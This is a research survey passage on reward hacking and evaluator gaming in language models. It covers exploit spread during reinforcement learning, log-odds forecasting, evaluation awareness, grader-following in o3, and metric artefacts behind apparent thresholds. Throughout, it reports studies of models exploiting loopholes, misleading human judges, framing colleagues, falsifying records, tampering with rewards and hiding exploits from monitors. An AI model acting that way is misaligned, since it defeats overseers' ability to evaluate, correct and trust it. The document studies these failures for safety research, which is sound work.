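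### What the model already knows about the exploit

A model that has read about an exploit is more likely to try it. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems with three planted loopholes. Their March 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduces an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025.

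In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them at most of the penalty strengths tested. In another version, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes, and didn't mention the loopholes in the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models used the loopholes very rarely without a hint, while the original models never did. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to exploit them, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt from the first version, all four models learned to exploit the loopholes.

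Golechha and colleagues got exploits from documents alone only after they drew more outputs per prompt and loosened the limit on how much an update could raise an output's probability. Harder problems made exploitation more consistent, and weaker KL penalties made it start sooner. When they compared six prompts with the 7-billion-parameter model, the exploit appeared with all six, first with a prompt that asked for it and last with one that forbade it.

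Even a few examples of an exploit may be enough for it to spread. *Countdown-Code* (Lyu et al., 2026) found that if about 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained exploits, the behavior returned during reinforcement learning. On a programming test that an 8-billion-parameter model hadn't trained on, its rate of exploit-like behavior rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. Models differ a lot, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced exploits less readily than expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models carried over little of what they learned from one problem to the next.

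An agent can also discover an exploit during a single long task, without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents often played several games in a series before they first cheated, and cheating was much more common after a first instance than overall. Cheating once may have made agents more likely to cheat again, but the same pattern would appear if some agents were more inclined to cheat from the start.

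### Why log-odds can give a warning

Under a KL penalty, the exploit that starts at one in a million has a share of 0.015 percent at λ = 5 and 0.11 percent at λ = 7. It reaches 50 percent at λ = 13.8. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of the first two shares, −8.8 and −6.8, gives this value, while extending a line through the shares themselves gives about 1,060.

Such small shares are hard to measure. Finding about ten exploits takes 67,000 outputs at λ = 5 and 9,000 at λ = 7. Ten exploits are enough to estimate the log-odds to within about 0.3, so the predicted takeover would typically lie between λ = 12.5 and 16. That range is still a useful warning, and a training run produces many of the necessary outputs anyway. But someone who tests 100 outputs at each checkpoint will probably see no exploits at either value of λ.

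The research group EleutherAI showed the difference between the two scales by fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on programming exploits and measuring at successive checkpoints how often the model used other kinds of exploits.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | −8.1 |
| 6 | 0.3% | −5.8 |
| 15 | 0.45% | −5.4 |
| 25 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| 44 | 6.6% | −2.6 |
| 76 | 35% | −0.6 |
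| 100 | 44% | −0.2 |
| 228 | 61% | 0.4 |

By checkpoint 25, the rate had completed less than 2 percent of its eventual rise, while the log-odds had completed more than 40 percent of theirs. The log-odds in the first row are rough because they are based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The model was also trained with supervised learning, so it didn't have to discover the exploit before learning it.

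To estimate exploit rates too low to measure by counting, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were several hundred to 100,000 times too low. One reason is that most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62 percent followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything, compared with 17 percent at checkpoint 44. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, and it separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But the test had only 16 cases, and most of the cases in which the exploit stayed rare came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart.

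Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the model's log-odds of solving each problem honestly and of exploiting it, and learns from past runs how a reward on one problem shifts the log-odds on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the typical onset for eight new setups with the larger one, and were off by 11 percent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 24 percent on average, because individual runs varied so much. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, and onset came almost twice as late on average as with four ordinary orderings. The simulator can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen, because it needs earlier runs in which the exploit spread on the same problems.

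Log-odds don't always rise in a straight line. In the plain policy gradient example, they rise by only 0.7 during the first half of the wait. Extrapolating those measurements in a straight line would predict takeover after 10 million units instead of 1 million. Extrapolating 1/p would give the right answer, but a developer would need to know which equation applies. Real runs can also reverse. In some long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the model learn an exploit, collapse to almost no reward and then learn the exploit again.

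The measurement also depends on recognizing exploits. Citing a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, Deng and colleagues warn that penalizing detected exploits during training can teach a model to hide them. The measured log-odds could then fall while the true log-odds kept rising.

### Other misbehavior that comes with learned exploits

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models that learned to exploit programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues found this less consistently. After one training run, their 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on documents framed a colleague in 65 percent of the trials designed to test for this, but misbehaved in 2.5 to 5.5 percent of cases on three other tests. After a second run with a different random seed, it framed a colleague in 39 percent of trials.

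The exploits were probably not the only cause of the misbehavior. The 7-billion-parameter model also drifted slightly toward misbehavior when the researchers closed the loopholes and otherwise trained it the same way. The 32-billion-parameter model's misbehavior clearly increased compared with a control run without loopholes, but fine-tuning on the documents had already raised it before reinforcement learning began.

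These results provide little evidence about whether the other misbehavior arrives suddenly. Golechha and colleagues tested one run at every saved checkpoint and the other runs only once, just after exploitation had peaked. A single test at that point would give the same result whether misbehavior had jumped when the model learned the exploit or had been rising since the start of training.

The KL penalty may also make the change less visible. In two comparisons, models trained with a penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers haven't repeated these comparisons with more random seeds. If the effect is real, a developer who checked only the written reasoning for exploits would underestimate how far they had spread.

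## Whether gaming an evaluator requires a threshold of capability

Training can make a rare exploit more common even if the model has no representation of its outputs being scored. A more capable model might infer what is scoring its outputs and choose ones that score well.

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite statistics. Best-of-n may select an answer that happens to cite them, although the model that wrote it has learned nothing. With reinforcement learning, the model may develop a habit of citing statistics in every answer because such answers earned rewards. Or it may infer that a grader is scoring its answers and gives higher scores to those with statistics, and add them for that reason.

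Adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense requires deliberate manipulation of the proxy, and only a model that chooses outputs for their effect on the grader does this. Such a model would change its answers as soon as it believed that the grader rewarded something else, whereas a habit would persist after the grader changed, until further training removed it.

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by the weakness they use. The simplest use surface features such as length, and others use reasoning that only looks sound, a judge's blind spots, or the tests and tools around a task. The survey describes models moving up this scale as they become more capable. But a model can exploit a judge's blind spot out of habit, so the kind of exploit doesn't show whether the model represents its evaluator.

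### Why there might be a threshold

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that such strategies might cause phase changes that break their scaling laws.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model. This doesn't settle whether adversarial strategies require a minimum level of capability, because both policies may have been below any such threshold. The experiment also didn't test manipulation of people, because it used a fixed reward model to represent the goal.

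One reason to expect a threshold is that gaming an evaluator may take several abilities at once. The model might have to recognize that there is an evaluator, infer what it rewards, find an output the evaluator overrates, and produce that output without raising suspicion. If there are k steps that each succeed independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^k. A 1 percent increase in p then raises the chance of success by about k percent.

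If gaming the evaluator takes ten steps, each with an independent probability p of success, it works 0.1 percent of the time at p = 0.5, 3 percent at p = 0.7, 35 percent at p = 0.9 and 90 percent at p = 0.99. The success rate rises steeply but without a jump, though the model's behavior can still jump when it chooses between strategies. Suppose honest work scores 0.5 on average, while gaming scores 1 if all ten steps succeed and 0 otherwise. A model that always chooses the option with the higher expected score stays honest until p reaches 0.933 and then switches to gaming. If a failed attempt scores −1 because someone notices it, the switch comes at p = 0.972.

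Training can make gaming appear more suddenly as capability increases, because it reinforces only attempts that earn a reward. If a model tries a ten-step gaming strategy in 1 percent of its outputs, it succeeds about once in 100,000 outputs when each step has a 50 percent chance of success, and about once in 290 when each has a 90 percent chance. With 256 outputs per training step, that is one success every 400 training steps in the first case and nearly one per training step in the second.

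### Why the onset might be gradual

The ten-step example assumes that a strategy earns nothing unless every step succeeds, and that the model gets only one try at each step. It also considers a single evaluator, although some evaluators are much easier to game than others. The table shows how the chance of success changes if the model can retry each failed step once, and how it changes on average across five strategies that take 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

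| Success per step, p | Ten steps | Ten steps, one retry each | Average of five strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 39% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99.9% | 93% |

Retries make the strategy work at a lower level of ability, but its success rate still rises steeply as ability increases. The average success rate across several strategies rises much more gradually, because the model succeeds at short strategies well before long ones.

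A model can also raise its ratings with only a crude understanding of the evaluator. If it has learned only that people like agreement, it can flatter them, and if it has learned only that they like detail, it can write longer answers. If each successful step earned a tenth of the reward, the average reward would be p, which rises in a straight line. The threshold argument is therefore strongest for long strategies in which partial success earns nothing or gets the model caught.

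### Models that became more convincing

Misleading people requires little capability. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers chose rewards that resembled human judgment. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments or a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing up to 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program and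 paying more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't taking less care. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so flaws in the original reward probably caused the misleading behavior.

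None of this requires the models to represent the evaluator. They had never encountered these judges, but habits that raised the training reward, such as arguing more consistently for an answer, also worked on people. The researchers suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict what people would test, but a habit of getting simple cases right would have much the same effect. The researchers compared the models only before and after training, so the results don't show whether people's error rate rose gradually.

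Habits of this kind might lead to more deliberate manipulation. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) investigated whether a model that learns flattery goes on to tamper with the reward itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reinforcing some exploits can lead to more serious ones. If so, a model could reach tampering in stages. But as Wen and colleagues point out, the study used rewards designed to lead the model toward known kinds of misbehavior, so it can't establish how often this would happen in ordinary training.

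METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were exploiting flaws in realistic software engineering tasks. The report dealt mainly with one model, OpenAI's o3, so it is good evidence that capable models do this, but not of how the behavior changes with capability.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared more models, in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one setting, a customer-service model could improve its ratings by asking mainly satisfied customers for feedback. They tested four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first after further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploits by 32 to 170 percent across the four pairs. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

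Some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, so a minimum of competence matters. But capability alone doesn't predict how often a model exploits a task. Among the frontier models tested, Grok 4 exploited the tasks most often and two Claude models least often. Six models exploited the tasks more often when they reasoned for longer, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether the rate jumps at some point in training or grows smoothly.

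### How recognition of tests changes with model size

A model can treat an evaluation differently from ordinary use only if it can tell the two apart. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how each model's internal activations differed between prompts that suggested testing and prompts that suggested deployment, then used this difference to classify 400 other prompts. They scored the classification by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

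Chaudhary and colleagues report that the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows as a power law in model size. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor, so there is no threshold. The law can't hold for arbitrarily large models, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

The evidence for this law is weak. Three of the four model families contributed only one or two sizes, and the researchers left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size. They also used each model's best-scoring layer. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck.

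Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used a similar method on more model sizes within each family and also asked the models directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | AUROC from activations | Direct answers correct |
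|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

With 400 prompts, chance alone can easily move an AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, so some of the variation among the Qwen models may be noise. The decline among the Gemma models is too large to be noise. The results fit neither a steady power law nor a threshold above which models recognize tests. The Qwen models with the clearest signal in their activations did no better than guessing when asked, so researchers may be able to extract information from a model that the model doesn't use.

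*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested how well 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters could classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Each tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

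Much of this apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which a benchmark-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and the score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A model that relies on the usual link between format and evaluation would fail to recognize an evaluation that looked like ordinary use.

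Recognizing a test is also different from acting on it. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 13.2 percent, and telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2 percent. The models may have become more cautious because the prompt stressed that the answer mattered, whether or not they thought it was a test. Of 15 correlations between the study's measures, only one was statistically significant. If recognition, changes in behavior and the internal signals are this weakly related, they are unlikely to appear together at one level of capability.

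All of these models are much weaker than today's leading ones. The studies are evidence against a sharp threshold within the range of capability they covered, but a threshold is most plausible for long strategies, which may be beyond all of these models.

### Whether models act on beliefs about the grader

Training may matter more than model size. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined successive versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests.

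The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify records, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. In another scenario, metagaming increased over training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it learned that a low score would. Metagaming therefore depended on the incentives as well as the amount of training.

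*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior. It tests behavior because a model can write about a grader without acting on what it writes, and can act on beliefs it never writes down.

The experiment used two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on different invented documents. The first copy's documents described graders that reward one style of code and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then uses the first style in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30 percent, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model with a fixed habit would write the same way in both copies and have a gap of zero, while a model that follows the leaders' preference would have a negative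 gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of o3 from the same kind of training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost.

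The method gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Since the original also had a gap, following the grader seems to be a matter of degree.

This is the most direct evidence about adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense, and it favors a gradual onset. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers tested only some versions, and a rise between two of them could have been abrupt. The preferences in the documents were also easy to satisfy, and a model that can write code in a requested style may still be unable to carry out a multi-step strategy.

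The gap may also be rising more because models are more inclined to please graders than because they are better at it. The models EleutherAI trained were slow to learn exploits but learned them more readily when prompted to look for them. If models can already game an evaluator but rarely try, a small change in training could make the behavior common without any new capability.

### What recent system cards report

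Developers describe some of these tendencies in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

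Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating doesn't measure how often the models game their evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming and warns that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

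Rates of test recognition don't always rise from one model to the next. Forkast, a news site, reported in 2026 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had found written signs of test recognition in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. A lower rate would be good news if the model behaved well regardless of testing, but good test results may depend on the model recognizing the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduced it.

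A model that stops writing about graders may also still be reasoning about them. In the scenario about falsifying records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in 54.9 percent of samples from a late version of o3 in capability training, and in 2.7 percent from the version OpenAI released after alignment training. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released model had better motives or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders.

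## Whether the thresholds come from the choice of scale and metric

Whether a failure looks gradual or sudden depends partly on what researchers plot on each axis. Changing an axis alters some features of a curve but not others.

### Changing the pressure axis

Take the earlier best-of-n example, in which the gold score is d − 0.2d² and d is the square root of the KL divergence.

| n | log n | d | Gold score |
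|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 7.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.24 | 1.14 |

Plotted against n, the gold score rises steeply, peaks within the first 1.4 percent of the graph's width, and then declines so slowly that it looks flat. Plotted against log n, it peaks about 63 percent of the way across and then declines gradually. Plotted against d, it forms a symmetrical arch. The improvement looks sudden and lasting on the first graph, while on the third the score looks as if it rises and falls gradually.

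Any continuous, increasing rescaling of pressure keeps the measurements in the same order. The highest point therefore stays the highest, and a jump stays a jump of the same size. Steepness changes because it is the change in the goal per unit of the axis, and rescaling changes that unit.

A kink is sure to survive only if the rescaling is smooth. Suppose the goal rises by 3 per unit of pressure up to 2 and by 1 per unit after that. If each new unit equals one old unit below 2 and three old units above it, the goal rises by 3 per new unit throughout, and the kink disappears. A scale whose units change size abruptly can also put a kink into a smooth curve. If a developer cuts the learning rate tenfold at step 1,000, almost anything plotted against training steps will bend there. But no such scale can straighten a corner where the goal turns from rising to falling.

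How steep a decline looks depends on the axis, so a developer should judge it on the axis along which they take measurements. If performance on the goal collapses over 500 training steps, someone who measures it every 100 steps has about five chances to notice the decline while it is happening, but someone who measures it every 2,000 steps will probably have none.

### Why no measure of pressure is neutral

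KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, whether or not the change affected the reward. Suppose every answer a model writes involves 20 independent choices between equally good phrases, such as "for example" and "for instance", and the model picks each at random. If training fixes all 20 choices, the KL divergence rises by 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats, with no effect on the proxy or the goal. That is more than best-of-n produces with a million samples. Now suppose an agent approves 10 percent of refund requests and training makes it approve 90 percent. The KL divergence is only 1.8 nats, even though the agent now approves most requests instead of rejecting them.

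Gao and colleagues argue against using KL to compare optimization methods. Best-of-n only chooses among outputs of the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the changes made by earlier steps, so reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same gain. A peak at 6 nats under best-of-n and one at 60 nats under reinforcement learning therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is safer. The two methods also produce different policies, so switching between them does more than rescale the KL axis and can even change the height of the peak.

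The choice of axis matters within one method too. Gao and colleagues' larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, but it reached a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps, so it would have peaked later if plotted against steps. Their KL penalty raised the proxy score at the peak without changing the KL divergence at which the peak occurred, so the peak shifts to a higher value when plotted against proxy score.

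The proxy score has some advantages as an axis, because the optimizer raises it directly and the developer always knows it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. The two methods still differed, in that reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but then peaked at a higher gold score.

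The proxy score can stay the same while the policy changes. Plotted against proxy reward, the decline in true reward that Pan and colleagues saw when they gave traffic agents finer control would therefore look almost vertical, even if it was gradual.

### Pass-or-fail metrics

Researchers have long disputed the choice of vertical axis in plots of language models' abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them.

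Suppose models of increasing size are tested on addition problems with five-digit answers, and an answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in size halves the model's loss per digit, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right digit.

| Relative size | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
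|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

As models get larger, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of correct answers seems to rise suddenly from zero. A short test exaggerates this effect, since with 50 questions the smallest model would score exactly zero 98 percent of the time.

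Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models. The improvement became smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer pass or fail. When they kept the pass-or-fail score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also deliberately created an emergent ability in networks that compress and reconstruct images, whose error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

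Counting harm as present or absent can produce the same effect. Suppose raters mark an answer as harmful if its severity is above 3, and average severity rises steadily from 0 to 4 as optimization pressure increases. If severity is normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 1, the raters mark 0.1, 2, 16, 50 and 84 percent of answers at averages of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the standard deviation is 0.25, they mark fewer than one answer in 10,000 at an average of 2, half at 3 and nearly all at 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same mechanism in benchmarks that turn a continuous score into success or failure.

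A pass-or-fail metric tends to hide a harm while it is rare, but it also tends to magnify the first damage to something that works well. If a task takes 20 steps and overoptimization lowers the reliability of each step from 99 to 95 percent, the share of tasks completed without an error falls from 82 to 36 percent.

Changing the metric can also move a peak, unlike rescaling the pressure. In the earlier example of a rare exploit under best-of-n, making the exploit more harmful moved the peak from about n = 400 to n = 6, even though the model's outputs stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to decide how bad each outcome is before they can say where optimization starts to do harm.

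### Abrupt changes under continuous metrics

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers use continuous metrics. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On four of 12 tests, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For two of these tests, both made up of exam questions, they also measured the probability the models gave the right answer, and the turning point remained. But performance climbed gradually after that point, so this looks more like a change in slope than a jump.

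Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a continuous score. On this score, performance improved smoothly on a set of Persian questions but still rose sharply on exam questions and arithmetic. Sorting the questions by difficulty helped explain the sharp rises. As models grew, they first got worse at hard questions, for example because they overlooked a "not", while results on easy questions rose and then fell. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance improved on both. Likewise, the average score on a goal could stay flat as optimization pressure increases, even while results improve on some prompts and worsen on others.

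A continuous metric doesn't guarantee predictability either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with the mirage paper, traces how a model's probabilities are turned into a multiple-choice score. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with computing power for about 90 percent of questions. That fell to about 40 percent after the probability was divided by the total for all the listed options, because the score then also depended on how the wrong options changed. The Brier score, a continuous metric, didn't restore the lost predictability. Similarly, whether an exploit wins depends on the reward from honest strategies as well as its own.

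More recent work has also found abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the probability of the correct token rises sharply during training and across model sizes. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behavior reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

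The other reply to the mirage argument is that some outcomes really are all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails completely, and a car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no studies on whether people's judgments have thresholds of this kind. If the harm is all-or-nothing, a pass-or-fail metric is the right way to count it, but a continuous quantity, such as the log-odds of an exploit, is better for predicting it.

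### Averages that hide jumps

Averaging can easily hide a jump, but it can't create one, because an average of continuous curves is continuous. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts the goal drops from 1 to 0 at some value of d, and these values are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The average then falls in a nearly straight line, by half a point per unit of d, even though the drop on each prompt is sudden. The smooth reinforcement learning curves that Gao and colleagues measured are averages over many prompts, so they don't rule out sudden failures on individual prompts. Barez and colleagues describe a study that examined the changes between successive checkpoints of models trained with human feedback and found failures that checkpoint averages had missed.

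There is good evidence that averages hide sudden changes in ordinary training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model predicts) in more than 100 training runs. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then leveled off. The average loss was smooth because these drops happened at different times for different tokens. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found groups of related examples that models learned abruptly while the overall loss changed smoothly.

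Averaging over random seeds has the same effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. They did 200 runs per model size, which differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, so the average rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring hadn't caused it. The collapses in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation fit this pattern, since results varied enormously between runs just before the median fell.

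A gradual change in the average is little reassurance to a developer who trains only one large model, since that model may end up in either group. Zhao and colleagues also found one sudden change across the whole population of runs. Almost no run succeeded when the models had two layers, but some did with three.

### Coarse sweeps that invent jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models of four sizes. The largest was 26 times as big as the next, so almost any improvement between those two would look sudden. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that some abilities grew smoothly during training, even though they seemed to appear suddenly when researchers compared finished models of different sizes. Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) warns about one of its own results.

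The remedy is to take another measurement in the middle of the gap and repeat. Intermediate values show that the drop is a steep slope, provided they appear in individual runs and not only in the average. If the whole drop is still confined to one half of the gap after each new measurement, a jump becomes more likely. With network size, this process has to stop at some point because a layer has a whole number of units. The trusted policy in one of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks has a single hidden layer of four units, so the next wider layer has five. On an axis like that, there may be no difference between a jump and a very steep slope.

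### Checking a claimed threshold

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a claim of emergence with a continuous score, questions grouped by difficulty, different prompts, and measurements inside the model. A claim about Goodhart failure also needs checks on the scale used for optimization pressure, the random seeds, and the spacing of the measurements. The table applies checks like these to the 2022 best-of-n results and to the phase transition in the highway merge.

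| Question | Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | Pan and colleagues, highway merge |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of threshold is it? | A peak in a smooth curve | A sharp drop and a change of strategy |
| Would it survive another pressure axis? | Yes, a peak survives any increasing rescaling | A jump would, but a steep slope might not |
| Is the goal measured continuously? | Yes, by the gold reward | Yes, by a reward based on commute times and acceleration |
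| Could averaging hide or blur a jump? | Yes, on individual prompts | Unclear, since no repeated training runs are reported |
| How close together are the measurements? | Every n can be estimated from the same samples | Separate network sizes, with no finer sweep around the drop |
| Does behavior change at the threshold? | Not examined | Yes, the car stops merging |

The best-of-n result holds up well as a claim about the average. For the highway result, it is still unclear how sharp the drop was. The Polynomaly benchmark, which Pan and colleagues built from such policies, can't settle this. They labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which are the policies a gradual decline would produce. To settle the question, someone would have to train many networks with different random seeds at each size around the drop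 and report every run as well as the average.

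## Whether small experiments warn of failures in more capable systems

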